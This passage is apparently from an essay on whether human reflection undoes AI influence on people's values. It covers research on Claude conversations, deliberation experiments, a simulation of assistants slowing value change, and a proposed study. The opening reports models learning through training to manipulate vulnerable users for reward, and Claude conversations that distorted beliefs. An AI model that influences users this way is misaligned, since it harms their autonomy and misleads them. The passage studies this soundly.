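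Another language model played the users in place of real people, and the researchers designed the vulnerable users to reward bad advice. The experiments therefore don't measure how common such people are or how much a model would change them. They show that a model can learn, through training, to influence users in ways that earn reward but that nobody intended.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such influence in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, used AI to identify conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, lead her to hand over her moral judgments, or lead her to act against her own values. Each kind of risk was severe in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle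 carried at least a moderate risk of some kind. In typical cases involving moral judgments, people repeatedly asked whether they or their partners were in the wrong, and accepted Claude's verdict.

The researchers found no clear case of someone making a moral judgment that went against her own values. But they could detect one only if she expressed regret or something similar in the same conversation. Someone whose values an AI had thoroughly changed would have nothing to regret, so this method would miss the cases that matter most here.

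Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with at least a moderate risk got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. Most of the users who adopted false beliefs kept them. But some people who had sent messages written by Claude soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Ratings were lower in those cases, partly because the researchers used regret to identify them. These people rejected the AI's influence after seeing its results, without any ideal reflection. The people who still believed what Claude had told them had seen no such results to make them reconsider.

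The evidence is less clear on whether training on human approval makes this worse. The researchers used a model of human preferences, like those used in training, to choose among Claude's answers to 360 artificial prompts. This did not much change how often the answers were disempowering. That is better than a large increase, but it also means that ordinary preference training may do little to prevent such answers.

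### Whether people converge when they think harder

Idealization depends on reflection, so it matters whether reflection makes people less sensitive to irrelevant details of how a case is presented. In a 2012 study, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this on professional philosophers, who might be expected to be less sensitive than most people. They presented familiar moral cases in different orders. In one pair, a runaway trolley threatens five people, who can be saved by diverting it toward one person in the first case and by pushing someone in front of it in the second. Participants judged whether each action was acceptable. The order affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. It also affected which general moral principles the philosophers accepted afterward.

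In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported that order effects were no smaller when participants had to pause and consider other versions of a case. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issue, or that they already had a stable opinion about it, were just as susceptible. If the order of two short stories can influence which principle an expert accepts, it is hard to be confident that reflection would erase the effects of ten years in a virtual world.

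But the participants were answering a survey, not reflecting for years. A philosopher who noticed the order had influenced her could correct for it, and an extrapolation could present the cases in every order and compare the results. The studies are good evidence against relying on expertise and a short pause, but weaker evidence about what an ideal procedure could achieve.

Longer deliberation has narrowed disagreement in some settings and widened it in others. In 2019, the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues gathered about 500 American voters for a long weekend called America in One Room. The voters read balanced briefings, questioned experts and talked in mixed groups, and Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals.

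A smaller experiment in Colorado in 2005 had the opposite result. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie asked residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with people from their own city. Discussion made most groups more extreme, and the gap between the two cities grew. The experiments differed in several ways, so we can't be sure why their results differed, but the mix of people in each group probably mattered. Residents of the arts city and of the virtual worlds might also grow further apart if they reflected only with members of their own group.

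An AI can also help run the deliberation. In a study published in *Science* in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had an AI mediator draft statements of a group's common ground and revise them in response to criticism. Participants generally preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided. AI mediation might make good deliberation much cheaper, but it is less useful for finding out whether reflection undoes an AI's influence, because the mediator could have caused some of the agreement.

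### A simulation in which values follow a changing world

Since nobody can wait decades to see how AI changes a society, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* uses a simulation. It models 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. A person's values, V, are a point in a space with 60 dimensions. The assistant's estimate of those values is M, and the values that would best suit current social conditions are E. Leaving out the influence of neighbors and random changes, each step updates V and M as follows:

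V ← V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

M ← M + λ(V − M)

The assistant pulls the person toward its estimate with strength α, while experience pulls her toward E with strength w. The number λ is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate. That estimate is based on her past, so the assistant holds her back when conditions change. If E moves at a constant speed, her values eventually trail it by

(1 + α/λ)/w steps

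The simulation's default settings are w = 0.05 and α = λ = 0.1. With these settings, an assistant increases her lag from 20 steps to 40. After a sudden change in conditions, people with more influential assistants take longer to recover. They also keep using the assistants, because usage in the model depends on how well the assistant's estimate matches their values, even if both are badly out of date.

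The paper also considers a society whose conditions respond to people's values. Suppose conditions move toward the average person's values as strongly as people learn from conditions, with both strengths set to 0.05. Compared with the speed that outside forces alone would produce, society then changes half as fast without assistants and a third as fast with assistants at the default settings.

These results show how assistants could slow moral change without anyone intending it. But we can't use the model to test whether people would eventually recover, because it assumes they would. In the basic model, everyone keeps moving toward a standard that AI can't affect. If E stops moving, the assistant's estimate catches up with the person's values and its pull disappears, so people end up with the same values however influential their assistants were.

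Removing that standard reverses the conclusion. If w is zero, the two updates leave λV + αM unchanged, so the person and her assistant settle at

(λV₀ + αM₀)/(λ + α)

where V₀ and M₀ are their starting points. With α and λ equal, they meet halfway between her original values and the assistant's first estimate of them. Half of any mistake in that estimate becomes a permanent part of her values. The crux is therefore whether real people have anything like E, a standard that keeps correcting them regardless of what an AI does. For factual beliefs, evidence can play that role. For a choice between a quiet life and an exciting one, it is much less clear that anything does.

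The assumptions of older opinion models also determine their results. According to the paper, people in these models who keep averaging their views with their neighbors' reach a consensus if the network is well enough connected. They usually settle into lasting disagreement if they stay partly attached to their original opinions, and they can split into separate groups if they listen only to people like themselves.

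The paper's proposed remedy is an assistant that weakens its pull on a person's values when they fall behind E, the values that suit the new conditions. In the simulation, this speeds up recovery, especially if the assistant also updates its estimate faster. But the assistant has to know how far the person's values are from E, and designers who knew what E was would already have settled much of the dispute about whose values to use.

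### An experiment that would come closer

Researchers could test more directly whether reflection undoes an AI's influence by influencing people in different ways, having them all go through the same long deliberation, and measuring how much of the difference in their values remains. They might recruit several thousand adults, record their values, and randomly divide them into three groups. One group would spend six months with an assistant that favored independence and novelty, another with an assistant that favored community and stability, and the third without an assistant. Reasonable people disagree about these values, so neither assistant would have to push anyone toward something harmful. Participants would agree beforehand to let researchers try to influence them, without knowing in which direction.

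The researchers would then randomly choose half of each group to deliberate for perhaps 40 hours over three months. These people would learn how the assistants had tried to influence them, study the same balanced material, reflect alone, and talk with people from all three groups. No AI would take part. The other half would wait, which would show how much of the influence fades by itself.

Suppose the two assistants first create a gap of 0.40 standard deviations between their users. The made-up results below show how the waiting group would help interpret what happens next.

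| Gap among those who waited | Gap among those who deliberated | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | The influence faded without deliberation |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | Deliberation removed most of what was left |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | The influence survived this much deliberation |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | Deliberation revived or enlarged the difference |

Comparing the users of both assistants with the group without an assistant would show whether the users returned to the values they would otherwise have had. The users of the two assistants might converge on values that this group doesn't share, so their agreement alone wouldn't show that the influence had gone.

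The study would have to be large, because a small one that found no gap would be weak evidence of convergence. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 0.20 standard deviations at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 400 people in each group. For a gap of 0.05 standard deviations, they would need about 6,300, and more if people who deliberated together influenced one another.

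Researchers could also vary how the assistants influenced people. If people kept values they had acquired through honest argument but dropped those acquired through flattery, this would support judging an AI by its methods. Researchers could vary how people deliberated too, with some reflecting alone and others only with users of the same assistant.

Forty hours of discussion would still fall far short of ideal reflection, and six months with an assistant is a mild influence compared with life in a city that an AI has rebuilt. Measuring the gap after 10, 20 and 40 hours would show whether it was still shrinking at the end, in which case more time might close it. If it had stopped shrinking after 20 hours, people who expect convergence would need to explain what further reflection would add. A follow-up a year later could show whether people who had agreed in the discussions still agreed in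 private.
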